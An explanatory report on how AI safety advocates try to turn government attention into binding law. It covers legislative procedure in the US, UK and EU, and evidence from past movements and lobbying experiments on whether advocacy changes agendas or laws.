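# How AI safety advocates influence national governments, and what turns attention into law

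## What are the steps from attention to law, and who is pushing?

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that press governments to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as humans losing control of a system or someone using one to cause mass casualties. They have been a visible force in politics since 2023. Since then, legislators have held hearings on the risks, governments have held a series of international summits, and scientists, executives and ministers have signed many statements. Binding rules, which companies must obey and a public body can enforce, are much rarer. The European Union and a few American states have some for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), but by December 2026 neither the US Congress nor the UK Parliament had passed such a statute.

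Government attention to AI safety has not grown steadily. Britain called the first summit, in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. The Paris summit in early 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, the British policy adviser Whittlestone suggests several possible causes, including changes of government and a stronger sense of competition over AI.

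Political scientists distinguish agenda entry, the point at which officials begin to deal with an issue, from formal action, an official decision with legal or administrative effect. Many issues get onto the agenda but never lead to formal action. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews four decades of attempts to explain why, and much of the explanation is procedural.

### From a hearing to a statute

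The usual route runs from attention to a hearing, then a bill, a committee, a vote of the full chamber, a signature and finally enforcement. Veto points are stages along this route at which one person or body can stop a proposal. Each one adds to the status quo advantage, which means that existing policy tends to survive because blocking a change is easier than making one. Washington, London and Brussels have veto points at quite different stages.

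| | US Congress | UK Parliament | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a law | Any member of either chamber | Ministers; other members in a small share of the time | Normally only the European Commission |
| Who controls the timetable | Committee chairs and majority leaders | The government, in the House of Commons | The Commission, until it proposes; then Parliament and Council |
| Main veto points | Committee chair, House leadership, 41 senators, president | The government | The Commission, a majority in Parliament, a blocking minority of member states |
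| Last step before law | President's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers | Royal assent, a formality | Parliament and Council approve one text |

In Washington a bill's introduction is weak evidence of anything, since any member can introduce one. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes what follows. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair picks the few that get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A hearing commits nobody to anything, and a bill can advance without one. In the House, majority leaders then choose what reaches the floor, either by a fast route that needs two-thirds of the votes or through a Rules Committee on which the majority holds nine of thirteen seats. The Senate is harder. No rule there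 lets a simple majority end debate on a bill, so supporters usually need 60 of 100 votes, and a single senator who withholds consent can cost them days. Both chambers must then pass identical text, and the president may still veto it. Whatever has not become law when the two-year Congress ends has to start again. (A president can avoid all this with an executive order, which the next president can revoke.)

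Britain has fewer points at which a bill can be stopped, and the government controls most of them. Parliament's Standing Order 14 gives bills from ordinary members precedence on thirteen Fridays in each session. Apart from those Fridays, 20 days for opposition parties and 35 for backbench debates, ministers decide what the Commons discusses, as Lilly explained during the Brexit disputes in *Who should control the parliamentary timetable?* Lilly wrote that about 5% of private members' bills had become law over the previous decade. The Institute for Government tracked 2,516 such bills from 2010 to 2024 and found that the main obstacle was second reading, the first debate on a bill's principle. More than half of the bills that passed second reading and secured a committee date became law. Five bills from members of the Lords, where sympathetic experts often sit, became law in fourteen years.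 A government with a Commons majority can normally pass what it wants, so an advocate with the support of a hundred backbenchers but no minister is still far from getting a law passed.

In Brussels, as in London, the hard part is getting a proposal at all. Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, can ask the Commission to propose a law, but the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons. Once it does propose one, a committee of the Parliament appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position and leads its negotiations. Parliament and the Council then negotiate a common text, largely in trilogues, informal meetings that the Commission also attends. First reading has no deadline, while at second reading each institution has three months, or four with an extension. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, more than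 85% of the laws adopted this way pass at first reading or early in the second. The European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* puts the figure at 100% for the 2019–2024 term. Most of the bargaining therefore happens early, among a few negotiators, and an advocate who arrives at second reading has probably missed it.

Even a signed law is only a binding rule if some public body has the powers and staff to enforce it.

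### Six even chances

Suppose an AI bill in Congress has to clear six steps: the committee chair takes it up, the committee approves it, the House passes it, it gets 60 votes in the Senate, the chambers agree on one text, and the president signs it. If it has an even chance at each step (an invented number), the probability that it becomes law is ½^6, which is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. If advocates win over the chair and make the first step certain, that probability doubles to 1 in 32, or about 3.1%, but the bill still fails about 97% of the time.

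LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists 19,315 measures for the Congress of 2023–2024, of which 275 (1.4%) completed the process. In the first fourteen and a half months of the following Congress, TribLive counted 79 enactments from 14,273 measures (0.6%), using the GovTrack database. These rates probably understate the chances of a bill with serious backing, because the totals include resolutions that cannot become law and bills that their sponsors never expected to pass. They also miss proposals enacted as part of other bills. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) notes that American procedure often lets people attach a favoured proposal to legislation that is already moving.

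Equal odds at every step are the least realistic part of the example. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that one step has a 5% chance and the other five have 90% each. The bill then passes about 3% of the time. Doubling the 5% brings that to nearly 6%, while raising one of the 90% steps to 100% brings it only to 3.3%. Private members' bills in Britain look a lot like this. The steps also aren't independent. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority, and a chair may refuse to take up a bill because it lacks the votes at later steps. So a win at an early step can greatly improve a bill's chances or barely change them. This matters because research on earlier movements finds that they affect early steps more than late ones.

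### Windows and coalitions

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon explained how proposals get through government by describing three streams that run more or less separately: problems that catch officials' attention, policies that specialists work on for years, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and the interests of those in power. Change becomes possible in a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. Attention moves faster than drafting, so the proposal usually has to exist first; in Kingdon's phrase, quoted by Cairney and Zahariadis, advocates "lie in wait" for a problem to which they can attach it. US policy on AI before ChatGPT shows what happens when workable proposals are missing. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 federal documents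 on AI from 2016 to 2020 and found a great deal of concern about ethics, which often failed to become any specific policy. Schiff tentatively suggests that many of the remedies looked technically unworkable or clashed with what policymakers were willing to value. Privacy concerns fared better, perhaps because people thought engineers could fix the problem.

Later scholars split the window in two. In the version that Signé credits to Herweg and colleagues, an agenda window joins a problem to a proposal, and a separate decision window depends on party numbers, vetoes and bargaining. An accident or scandal may open the agenda window without affecting the decision window. Even the agenda window may not open, because a focusing event (a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem) does more where organised groups are already in place to use it. Whittlestone therefore advises advocates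 to draft rules now that have no chance today, so that they are ready when interest next rises. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht forecast a brief American window just after the 2026 midterm elections.

The advice is sensible, but the theory behind it is loose. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, acknowledges the complaint that researchers use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on what they mean. If the only sign of an open policy window is that a law passed, the window can't explain why the law passed.

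Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the main alternative, the advocacy coalition framework, in the 1980s. Its unit of analysis is the advocacy coalition, a set of organisations and officials who share a policy aim and coordinate to reach it, and it should be applied over a decade or more. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, explain that members will trade away details long before they give up core beliefs, so allies and opponents tend to stay the same. Major change then needs a shock from outside the field, a shock inside it, learning, a negotiated agreement or some mixture, and none of these is enough without a coalition able to exploit it. Müller-Perron and a co-author (2025) applied the framework to AI policy under President Biden. They identify two coalitions, "innovation regulationists" who wanted minimal rules and "ethical regulationists" who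 wanted stricter ones, and conclude that the first group moved policy towards limited regulation. That may be right, but given the passage rates above, we would expect limited regulation even if nobody had lobbied.

According to the framework, opponents negotiate seriously when both find the present situation unacceptable and neither can pursue its goals elsewhere. American AI politics does not obviously meet that condition, since advocates who lose in Congress can still try the state legislatures. This is one reason people feel so strongly about preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject.

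### The advocates and their opponents

Six organisations recur in this history, and they do not all want the same thing.

- The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and now wants a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it.
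- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research non-profit in San Francisco, asks for safety duties on frontier developers, public money for testing and tighter control of advanced chips.
- ControlAI, based in London, asks for binding rules on the most powerful systems and a ban on superintelligence, and has taken that request to British parliamentarians one by one.
- Encode, which began as a network of students, asks for published safety practices and protection for whistleblowers, and defends the states' freedom to legislate.
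- Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that the former congressman Brad Carson helped to found, asks for federal safeguards and opposes preemption that would put nothing in place of state laws.
- PauseAI, a volunteer movement that started in the Netherlands, asks for a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful systems until developers can show that they are safe.

PauseAI relies on outsider tactics (protests, petitions, mass letters and publicity). The Washington groups mostly prefer insider tactics (meetings, briefings, testimony and help drafting bills). ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute use both.

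Their opponents include the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, trade associations such as TechNet and NetChoice, and Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign fund that may raise and spend without limit). They argue that strict rules would slow useful work and help China, and that one light federal standard would be better than fifty state laws. AI developers are harder to classify. Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 transparency law, for instance, while other companies fought earlier state bills. The AI Now Institute, which wants tougher regulation of the whole industry, accuses the companies of inconsistency. It says they called themselves "pro-regulation" throughout 2023, but the political message since then has been that regulation gets in the way of innovation.

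### Why influence is hard to prove

An organisation that takes credit for a law may deserve it, but most of the visible evidence would look the same if it did not. Lobbyists get few meetings and use them on people who are likely to agree, so the legislators they meet will support more AI bills than the ones they skip, even if no meeting changes a single mind. Events can also affect advocates and ministers at the same time. After ChatGPT appeared, advocates published more and ministers worried more, and both would have happened even if neither group had influenced the other. Advocates also have a reason to overstate their influence, because their donors pay for results. Their opponents may overstate it too. People in policy fights tend to exaggerate the power and malice of the other side, which Weible and Nohrstedt call the "devil shift", so an industry lobbyist who blames a bill on a powerful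 safety lobby may sincerely believe it and be wrong.

Process tracing reconstructs a single decision from dated drafts, emails, amendments and interviews. If a clause from an advocate's March memo appears word for word in a May bill, and no earlier draft contains it, the advocate very likely supplied it. The documents seldom show whether a similar law would have passed anyway.

Researchers compare countries to test whether a safety lobby is necessary or sufficient for passing an AI law. It is not necessary if a country passes a law with little or no lobby, and not sufficient if a country with an active lobby passes none. These comparisons are difficult because there are few countries to compare, they differ in many ways, and they copy one another.

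Randomised experiments deal best with the problem of receptive targets. Researchers choose at random which legislators receive a letter or a meeting, so the two groups differ only by chance, and any outside event affects both. This works well for outcomes such as a reply, attendance at a briefing or a decision to sponsor a bill, but not for the passage of laws. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.6% to 3.1%, the doubling in the invented example, a researcher would need roughly 1,500 bills in each group by the usual statistical standard. No legislature will produce 3,000 comparable AI bills, so evidence about the later steps has to come from documents and comparisons.

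## Did earlier movements change laws or only agendas?

Before 1920, American suffragists fought for the vote in one state legislature after another, so researchers can compare many attempts to pass the same law. King, Cornwall and Dahlin (2005), in *Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time*, found that legislators responded to the suffragists by taking up the issue, but that differences in the movement's tactics and organisation had less effect on a bill's outcome once it reached a vote.

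They explain the pattern by a "legislative logic" in which each step towards a law has stricter rules and larger consequences than the one before. One willing member can usually introduce a bill, and doing so doesn't require anyone outside the legislature to change what they do. Passing it takes a majority, sometimes more, and people then have to obey it. A movement's limited resources run down just as the number of legislators it needs goes up. Its support also shrinks, because some legislators who backed a bill when it had no real chance of passing will drop it when their vote might decide the outcome. So an early count of supporters probably overstates the votes a movement will have at the end.

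The suffrage evidence is narrower than the theory. In *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, Walgrave and Vliegenthart compare eleven studies of how movements affect political agendas. They report that King and colleagues tested lobbying, campaigning, framing, publications and the presence of suffrage organisations, and found that only lobbying had a significant effect. That analysis also compared each year's activity with legislation from the same year, so lobbying may have increased because legislators were already working on suffrage.

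Soule and King (2006) applied the same logic to the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed addition to the US Constitution that would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex. Movement organisations affected how many bills state legislators introduced, but the size of the effect depended on how strong the Democrats were in that state. *Where and How Do Movements Matter?*, by Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, summarises the two studies as showing that the women's movement shaped state agendas but made only a minimal difference to whether laws passed.

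A University of Washington history recounts that supporters reintroduced the Equal Rights Amendment in nearly every Congress of the 1950s and 1960s, but most versions never left committee. In the Congress of 1969–1970, Representative Martha Griffiths got it past the House Judiciary Committee with a discharge petition, which lets a majority of the House take a bill away from a committee. Congress sent the amendment to the states in 1972, and 38 of them had to approve it. In June 1982, at the end of the ratification campaign, the Illinois Senate voted 31 to 27 in favour, but the amendment failed there because Illinois required a three-fifths majority.

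### Lobbyists and the Equal Rights Amendment

People have blamed the failure of the Equal Rights Amendment on the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, on insurance companies and on several other groups. *Who Stopped the Equal Rights Amendment?* (Strickland, 2025) checked these claims against 6,952 individual votes and lobbyists' registrations from 374 state legislative sessions.

A simple comparison of states can't show that lobbying killed the amendment. Most of the lobbyists turned up in states that never ratified it, and the states that did ratify saw very little lobbying. But 30 states had approved it within a year of Congress proposing it, before the opposition was properly organised (Schlafly founded STOP ERA that September), and afterwards lobbyists on both sides went where they thought the outcome was in doubt. The states most inclined to ratify probably went first anyway, so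 the early approvals don't prove that speed alone won them.

Strickland therefore compared votes while holding constant the state, the year, public support and the legislators' party, sex and race. Among Democrats, lobbying had no visible relationship with votes. Among Republicans, each additional lobbyist for the amendment was associated with 5% higher odds of a yes vote, and each additional opponent with 1.7% lower odds. For a Republican with a 37% chance of voting yes, roughly the rate among white Republican men, 5% higher odds would raise that chance by about one percentage point. Insurance lobbying was not correlated with votes in the main analysis, though Strickland found a correlation among Republicans outside the South.

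Strickland estimates that 43 votes, all in Florida, might have switched to yes without the opponents' lobbyists, and that 22 might have switched to no without the supporters' lobbyists. Neither shift would have changed the result in any state. The make-up of the legislatures mattered more, since women and non-white members in both parties voted for the amendment more often.

Schlafly may still have helped defeat the amendment. The registers list only people who lobbied legislators in person, so they omit her and the newsletters, television interviews and protests through which she and others may have turned Republican voters against it. Strickland also can't rule out that lobbyists picked states where Republicans were already wavering. There is fairly good evidence that direct lobbying changed few votes at the final stage, but it doesn't show whether the wider campaign changed many.

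### Hearings and laws on the environment

The US environmental movement won far more than the amendment's supporters did. Congress passed more than thirty major environmental laws in the 1970s alone. If movements can affect whether Congress passes a law, the effect should be visible in this case.

Johnson and colleagues assembled yearly figures for 1961 to 1990. Congress held an average of 67 hearings a year on the environment and passed 11 laws. They measured the movement's activity using 482 environmental events from the *New York Times*, separating protests, such as marches and civil disobedience, from institutional activity, such as lawsuits, press conferences and the distribution of information. They measured its organisational capacity by counting the national environmental groups active each year, which rose from 92 to 503. They estimated how hearings and laws in one year depended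 on the movement's activity in the year before, allowing for party control, election years, public opinion, media coverage and air pollution.

The number of organisations was the best predictor of hearings. The coefficients in Johnson and colleagues imply that 100 additional organisations were associated with 33% to 48% more hearings the next year, depending on the other variables in the model. Protests and institutional events also predicted hearings, but only in the simpler models. Neither worse air pollution nor heavier media coverage reliably predicted more hearings.

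However, none of the three measures of the movement predicts how many laws Congress passed once the model includes the previous year's hearings. The number of hearings does predict it. Ten more hearings went with about 20% more laws the following year, or roughly two extra laws in an average year, so a movement that wins hearings may get laws indirectly. Olzak and Soule (2009) reached a similar result for the same decades. They found that institutional activity raised the number of hearings and that protest had no direct effect on legislation, according to Walgrave and Vliegenthart's summary.

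Johnson and colleagues found one direct path to laws, when protest and institutional activity were both high. By their estimates, with no protests in the previous year, an additional institutional event was associated with about 1% fewer laws, effectively no change. With ten protests, it was associated with about 3.5% more. *Movement organizations, synergistic tactics and environmental public policy* (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, 2010), the published version of the research, reports this as the only circumstance with any evidence that the movement directly influenced the passage of laws. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the radical flank effect, in which a disruptive fringe makes officials more willing to make concessions to moderates, provided there are moderates to negotiate with.

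AI safety advocates often cite the idea that movements need both insiders and outsiders, but this evidence covers only two kinds of public activity. The "insider" events are lawsuits and press conferences that reached a newspaper. The data exclude private meetings, briefings and help with drafting, and the researchers wanted figures on lobbyists or lobbying budgets, which did not exist. The result also rests on 30 yearly observations, which is few for a model with eleven predictors. And because the number of environmental groups and the number of hearings both rose through the period, anything else that rose with them could account for some of the link.

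The effect of protest also seemed to depend on who was in power. Protest was associated with fewer laws when Democrats, the movement's usual allies, held the presidency or had a larger advantage in Congress. It may annoy allies, or it may just be more useful against opponents. Johnson and colleagues say their data can't show which explanation is right. With Democrats in power, organisations and institutional activity brought more hearings but not significantly more laws.

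The congressional calendar affected hearings and laws more than anything the movement did in a single year. In election years Congress held about 36% fewer environmental hearings and passed about twice as many environmental laws. Members who are campaigning have less time for hearings and more reason to want a law to show voters. Congress also works on a two-year cycle, with most hearings in the first year and most bills passing in the second, before unfinished bills expire. Hearings in an election year are therefore harder to get and leave less time to act. Counting hearings is a misleading way to judge a campaign's progress, because hearings drop in the years when more laws pass.

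### Why studies of the same movement disagree

Jon Agnone, who co-wrote that research, had earlier reached a conclusion much more favorable to protest. A University of Washington news release describes his 2004 analysis of 406 pro-environmental laws from 1960 to 1994. Each additional protest in a year was associated with 2.2% more such laws, while lobbying, petitions and court cases had little effect. Since Congress passed about 12 of these laws a year, 2.2% is about a quarter of a law. Agnone said movements get politicians to respond by putting people in the streets, "not by schmoozing elected officials". But basic political conditions mattered much more than a single protest. A bill's chances were 75% better when Democrats controlled both houses, and more than 200% better in an election year.

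Agnone published a revised analysis in 2007, which extended the data to 1998. The estimated increase in laws per protest fell to 1.2%, according to an advocate's account in Grist. By simple addition, twenty protests would be associated with about 24% more laws, compared with 44% under the 2004 estimate. Public opinion had little influence of its own in the first version but some in the second. Both versions associated more protests with more laws, but the estimate nearly halved between them, so it is too unstable to use for planning a budget.

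The writer in Grist used Agnone's numbers to plan a budget, estimating that Step It Up, a student climate campaign that cost about $100,000, would on its own raise the odds of federal action by between 1.2% and 10%, while more than $150 million a year of conventional advocacy would have no measurable influence. Agnone's numbers can't support that comparison. They come from years in which lobbyists, lawyers and protesters were all at work, so they don't show what protest would achieve without the lobbyists and lawyers.

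A more useful part of Agnone's work is the claim that protest amplifies public opinion by making legislators notice a view that voters already hold. The Climate Emergency Fund (2026), which funds climate protest, relies on this claim in a review. Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020) compare it with a rival "joint-effect" model from the sociologist Marco Giugni, in which a movement's influence depends on other conditions, such as favourable opinion. An advocate would protest first under the first model and persuade the public first under the second. A statistical test can't distinguish the two models if it only measures whether protest and opinion have more effect together.

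A later study, *Friends or Foes?* (Olzak, Soule and colleagues, 2016), found nearly the opposite of Agnone's result. It followed more than 12,000 environmental bills from 1973 to 1996. Bills became law faster when there were more environmental lobbying organisations, but protest by the sponsor's constituents made no difference. Bills also did better when the sponsor's environmental voting record was close to the middle of Congress.

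| Study | Years | Outcome | Insider or institutional activity | Protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnone (2004) | 1960–1994 | Pro-environmental laws | Little effect | 2.2% more laws per protest |
| Agnone (2007) | 1960–1998 | Pro-environmental laws | Limited effect | 1.2% more per protest |
| Olzak and Soule (2009) | 1961–1990 | Hearings and laws | More hearings | No direct effect on laws |
| Johnson and colleagues (2010) | 1961–1990 | Hearings and laws | More hearings; more laws only alongside protest | More hearings; more laws only alongside institutional activity |
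| Olzak and colleagues (2016) | 1973–1996 | Speed at which bills became law | Faster, with more lobbying groups | No effect |

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study treats hearings. When Johnson and colleagues left the previous year's hearings out of their model of laws, each protest was associated with about 2.6% more laws. This is very close to Agnone's first figure, though with so few years of data they couldn't distinguish it from zero. When they included hearings, the estimate dropped slightly below zero. If protests lead to hearings and hearings lead to laws, holding hearings constant removes that part of protest's effect. The two results can then both be right, because Agnone's figure is closer to the total effect, while the estimate that includes hearings measures only the effect that doesn't pass through them.

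The same numbers could arise if protest had no effect and growing public worry about pollution produced the marches, the hearings and the laws. Controlling for public opinion helps, but polls on the environment were rare before 1970. Government action can also prompt protest. Soule and three co-authors found in 1999 that protests about women's issues followed congressional hearings and did not cause them. None of these studies assigned protest or lobbying at random, as researchers have since done with messages to individual legislators.

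The researchers also measured different things. Agnone counted laws that favoured the environment, while Johnson and colleagues counted every law on the subject, whichever side wanted it. Olzak and colleagues start in 1973, after the first Earth Day and the surge of new groups around 1970, and they ask whether protest in a sponsor's own constituency speeds up that sponsor's bill. Protest might well move the whole subject up the national agenda without helping a particular bill. Their 2016 result is therefore weaker evidence against Agnone than it looks, but quite good evidence that a local demonstration is unlikely to save a bill in trouble.

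### Most lobbying leaves policy where it was

Studies of famous movements mostly cover issues that made progress. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) tried to avoid this by sampling the issues lobbyists spend their time on. They drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, with more weight on the more active ones, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. That produced 98 issues, from trade with China to what a government health programme pays social workers in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

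About 60% of the campaigns Baumgartner and colleagues studied changed nothing. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the variation between success and failure, and the researchers blame a system with a tremendous bias towards the status quo. Defending existing policy was one of the best single predictors of winning. Most issues had one side seeking change and one defending existing policy, and the defenders won without doing anything if nobody in Congress took an interest.

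(A 40% chance of some change sounds generous beside the 1.4% of measures that completed the process in the Congress of 2023–2024. But these were issues that at least one organisation was paying someone to work on, an issue can produce several bills, and policy can change without a new statute.)

The figure for resources is evidence against the idea that a campaign can reliably buy a change in policy by outspending its opponents. It doesn't show that money is useless, because both sides of an issue often have some. Existing policy may also reflect what wealthy groups won years earlier, in which case they now only have to protect it.

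When policy did change, it tended to change a lot. This makes it hard to judge a campaign while it is still going on, because several years without any result could come before a large reform or mean that the campaign is hopeless. A donor can't tell from the legislative record alone which kind of campaign they are funding.

About 40% of the advocates whom Baumgartner and colleagues identified worked for the government. Committee chairs and agency officials usually had a preferred outcome and lobbied for it alongside outside groups. So it can be a mistake to ask whether advocates or officials were responsible for a law, since the officials may have been advocates all along. It also suggests that recruiting one official who will do the lobbying from inside could be worth more than another meeting with a neutral one, if there are any neutral ones to meet. (The researchers found very few.)

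*Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) examines the stages at which lobbying matters, using data from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, three of the few states whose legislatures publish which organisations support or oppose each bill. Lobbying did not win over the committee members who handled the bills, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the legislature's agenda, especially when the lobbyists opposed the bill. This fits the legislative logic and helps explain the status quo advantage, because a bill is easiest to influence before the vote, when opponents can keep it from coming up at all. However, lobbyists may just be good at guessing which bills will fail.

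Most places have no binding rule on AI safety, so advocates there are seeking change, and the side seeking change usually loses. When a state has passed a law and someone asks Congress to override it, advocates have the advantage because they are defending existing policy.

### How far the findings carry over

Some of this research fits AI safety groups better than the rest. Amenta (2010) counts established bodies such as the National Organization for Women as part of a movement, but leaves out politically active groups based on business or the professions, because their members do not lack political power. Suffragists did lack it, since they could not vote. A Washington organisation that employs policy specialists and has regular access to congressional staff looks more like the groups in Baumgartner's sample, or in Butler and Miller's three states, while PauseAI looks more like the environmental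 protesters. The findings about friendly governments also all rest on the assumption that a movement knows which party its friends are in, and environmentalists had a fairly dependable ally in the Democrats.

The pace of AI creates a different problem. The environmental studies follow a movement that built up its organisations over decades, and they look for effects a year later. Air pollution in 1975 was much the same problem as in 1974, so evidence from a hearing stayed relevant while a bill moved through Congress. Frontier AI can change considerably within a single Congress, and a bill that depends on technical details may be out of date before it reaches a vote. Fast progress probably also produces more alarming events, and so more chances to get onto the agenda, but it doesn't lower the number of votes a bill needs. The legislative logic therefore predicts many hearings and few laws,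 which is roughly what has happened in Washington since 2023. This is only modest support for the theory, since nearly all bills fail anyway.

Johnson and colleagues caution that they studied a period when the environmental movement was unusually active and Congress unusually interested, so the relationships they found might look different in quieter times. They are most confident that movements generally affect agendas more than laws, because studies of other movements found the same pattern.

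The finding is less certain outside the United States. All eleven studies that Walgrave and Vliegenthart compare are American. Their own research covers demonstrations in Belgium on 25 issues between 1993 and 2000. Belgium has disciplined parties and large coalition governments, which give outsiders fewer ways to influence policy than Congress does. Protest still affected which issues parliament, the government and legislation dealt with, partly because it brought media coverage that politicians responded to. Environmental and similar "new social movement" protests were especially effective at getting the attention of parliament and government. So the first half of the American finding seems to hold outside the United States. The Belgian study measures attention, however, so it can't show whether protesters got the laws they wanted.

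The order of difficulty is also different in a parliamentary system. Where ministers can count on a majority, the difficult and consequential step is their decision to introduce a bill. If the legislative logic is right, a movement in Westminster should be able to secure debates and expressions of support but lose its influence at that decision. Once a government takes up the cause, as the British government did during the climate campaign of 2005 to 2008, the remaining votes are easier.

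## Do meetings, briefings and letters change what legislators do?

ControlAI counts how many of the British parliamentarians it briefs then sign its statement. That share can't show whether the briefings worked, since the members who accept may already be receptive, but a group in this position could find out with little extra effort. Because it can't brief everyone in the same month, it could invite members in random order and compare those it has invited (including those who declined) with those still waiting.

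Lobbying looks more effective than it is when groups target receptive legislators, but comparisons can also understate its effect. Kalla and Broockman (2016) point out in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that if groups give money to doubters, donations will seem useless even when they work. Groups probably target both receptive legislators and doubters. Lobbyists on the Equal Rights Amendment went where the result was in doubt, but Serlin and You (2025) find in *Lobbying and Legislative Representation* that more conservative groups tend to lobby members of Congress from more conservative districts. Serlin and You estimate that lobbying has a small effect on votes, but they had to guess who lobbied whom from lobbyists' campaign donations, because US law doesn't require groups to name the legislators they contact.

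### Briefings from lobbyists

In *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer report four experiments they ran in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. They persuaded three working lobbyists to give their information to randomly chosen legislators.

The first study covered 81 of the 99 members of a Southern state's lower house and 16 bills to help military veterans. A disabled veteran who had interned at the legislature, and still campaigned there, tried to brief 24 members in person and met 22. A staff member for the legislature's own Veterans' Caucus met 25 of another 29. Each briefing covered four of the bills, chosen at random, and both briefers used the same information. Camp and colleagues then checked which members cosponsored each bill by publicly adding their names to it.

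Members cosponsored a bill 16.3% of the time when nobody had briefed them on it, 13.5% when the veteran had, and 26.7% when the staff member had. The last figure is too high because the staff member's briefings disproportionately covered two bills that were popular anyway. After adjusting for differences between the bills, Camp and colleagues estimate that the veteran's briefings lowered cosponsorship by 1.2 percentage points (95% range about −5 to +3) and the staff member's raised it by 4.0 (about −2 to +10).

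So this experiment doesn't establish that the staff member had any effect, although Camp and colleagues conclude that information can move legislators when it comes from nonpartisan staff. Better evidence for this comes from an experiment the year before. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes working for a caucus in a Southern legislature and briefing about 75 members on four bills each, which raised cosponsorship by about five points. This shows that information can matter, but not that a lobbyist would have been less effective with it.

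The other three experiments took place in a Northern state with full-time, well-staffed legislators. In 2016 a private college's lobbyist asked about 210 of them to tweet support for two items in the state budget, and sent each one a one-page research sheet on one of the two, chosen at random. Legislators tweeted support for 1.4% of the items covered by their sheet and 2.9% of the items that weren't. When the lobbyist tried again the next year, by post as well as email, the figures were 2.4% and 3.4%. In 2018 the president of a trade association emailed 96 legislators about student aid and did not email another 100, and nobody in either group tweeted about it.

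Tweeting was rare, but the 95% ranges in the college experiments still stop at about +1.3 and +2.4 points, too low even for a doubling of the usual rate. According to Camp and colleagues, Grose and co-authors (2022) had found a 12-point rise in public support when lobbyists took legislators' staff to dinner, but not when they made their case in the capitol building.

These experiments tested a narrower range of lobbying than the paper's title suggests. The college's lobbyist would not let party leaders be randomly assigned, so the experiments exclude them, and the fourth also excludes members with key committee posts. The lobbyists were also working on bills and budget items that had already been written. Camp and colleagues accept that lobbying may matter more earlier, when it can shape a draft or win over the person who controls the timetable. A randomised experiment can't easily test that,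 because each committee has only one chair.

The experiments don't measure the effect of long relationships either. All three lobbyists were already familiar to both the members they briefed and those they didn't, so any goodwill built up over the years is present in both groups. The experiments therefore measure what one or two more messages add. Party leaders also put pressure on both groups, so comparing the groups can't show how strong that pressure is.

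### Who gets the meeting

Kalla and Broockman tested whether identifying people as donors affects their access to Congress. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted more members of the House to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. It emailed the offices of 191 representatives from one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill, requesting a half-hour meeting with about a dozen local CREDO members. Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns. The email described them as "local campaign donors" to 64 randomly chosen offices and as "local constituents" to the other 127.

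| Most senior person who met the group | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Deputy chief of staff, legislative director or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Offices made senior people available three to four times as often when an email described the visitors as donors (12 of 64 offices, against 7 of 127). These numbers are small, but chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. The difference for members of Congress themselves is less certain. The word "donors" mainly changed who came to the meeting, with no clear difference in whether a group got one at all. The email did not claim that the visitors had given money to that particular representative.

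*Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) summarises two earlier laboratory exercises in which congressional staff filled in a mock diary. The staff favoured constituents, and a link to a political action committee made no significant difference. These results are compatible with CREDO's, because CREDO's visitors were all local. Staff may also be more careful about how they treat money when they know a researcher is watching.

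Better access did not visibly lead to more support for the bill. Only nine representatives cosponsored it during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and some of them came from offices that had never answered the request. The House never voted on it. With so few cosponsors, the experiment could have missed a real effect, and Kalla and Broockman say it reveals little about legislative outcomes. It suggests that a group with donors among its members will present its case to more senior people than a volunteer group with the same case, but it does not prove that donors get their way.

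### Emails and calls from voters

The best experimental evidence that contacting legislators changes their votes involves constituents. Daniel Bergan, a political communication researcher, worked with a New Hampshire coalition that wanted a smoke-free workplace law, and arranged for its supporters' emails to go to a random selection from 120 state legislators. Bergan (2023) recalls in *Seeking Policy Impact?* that the emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. The legislators received only about three emails each, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, but the effect is less surprising because each legislator represented only about 3,000 people.

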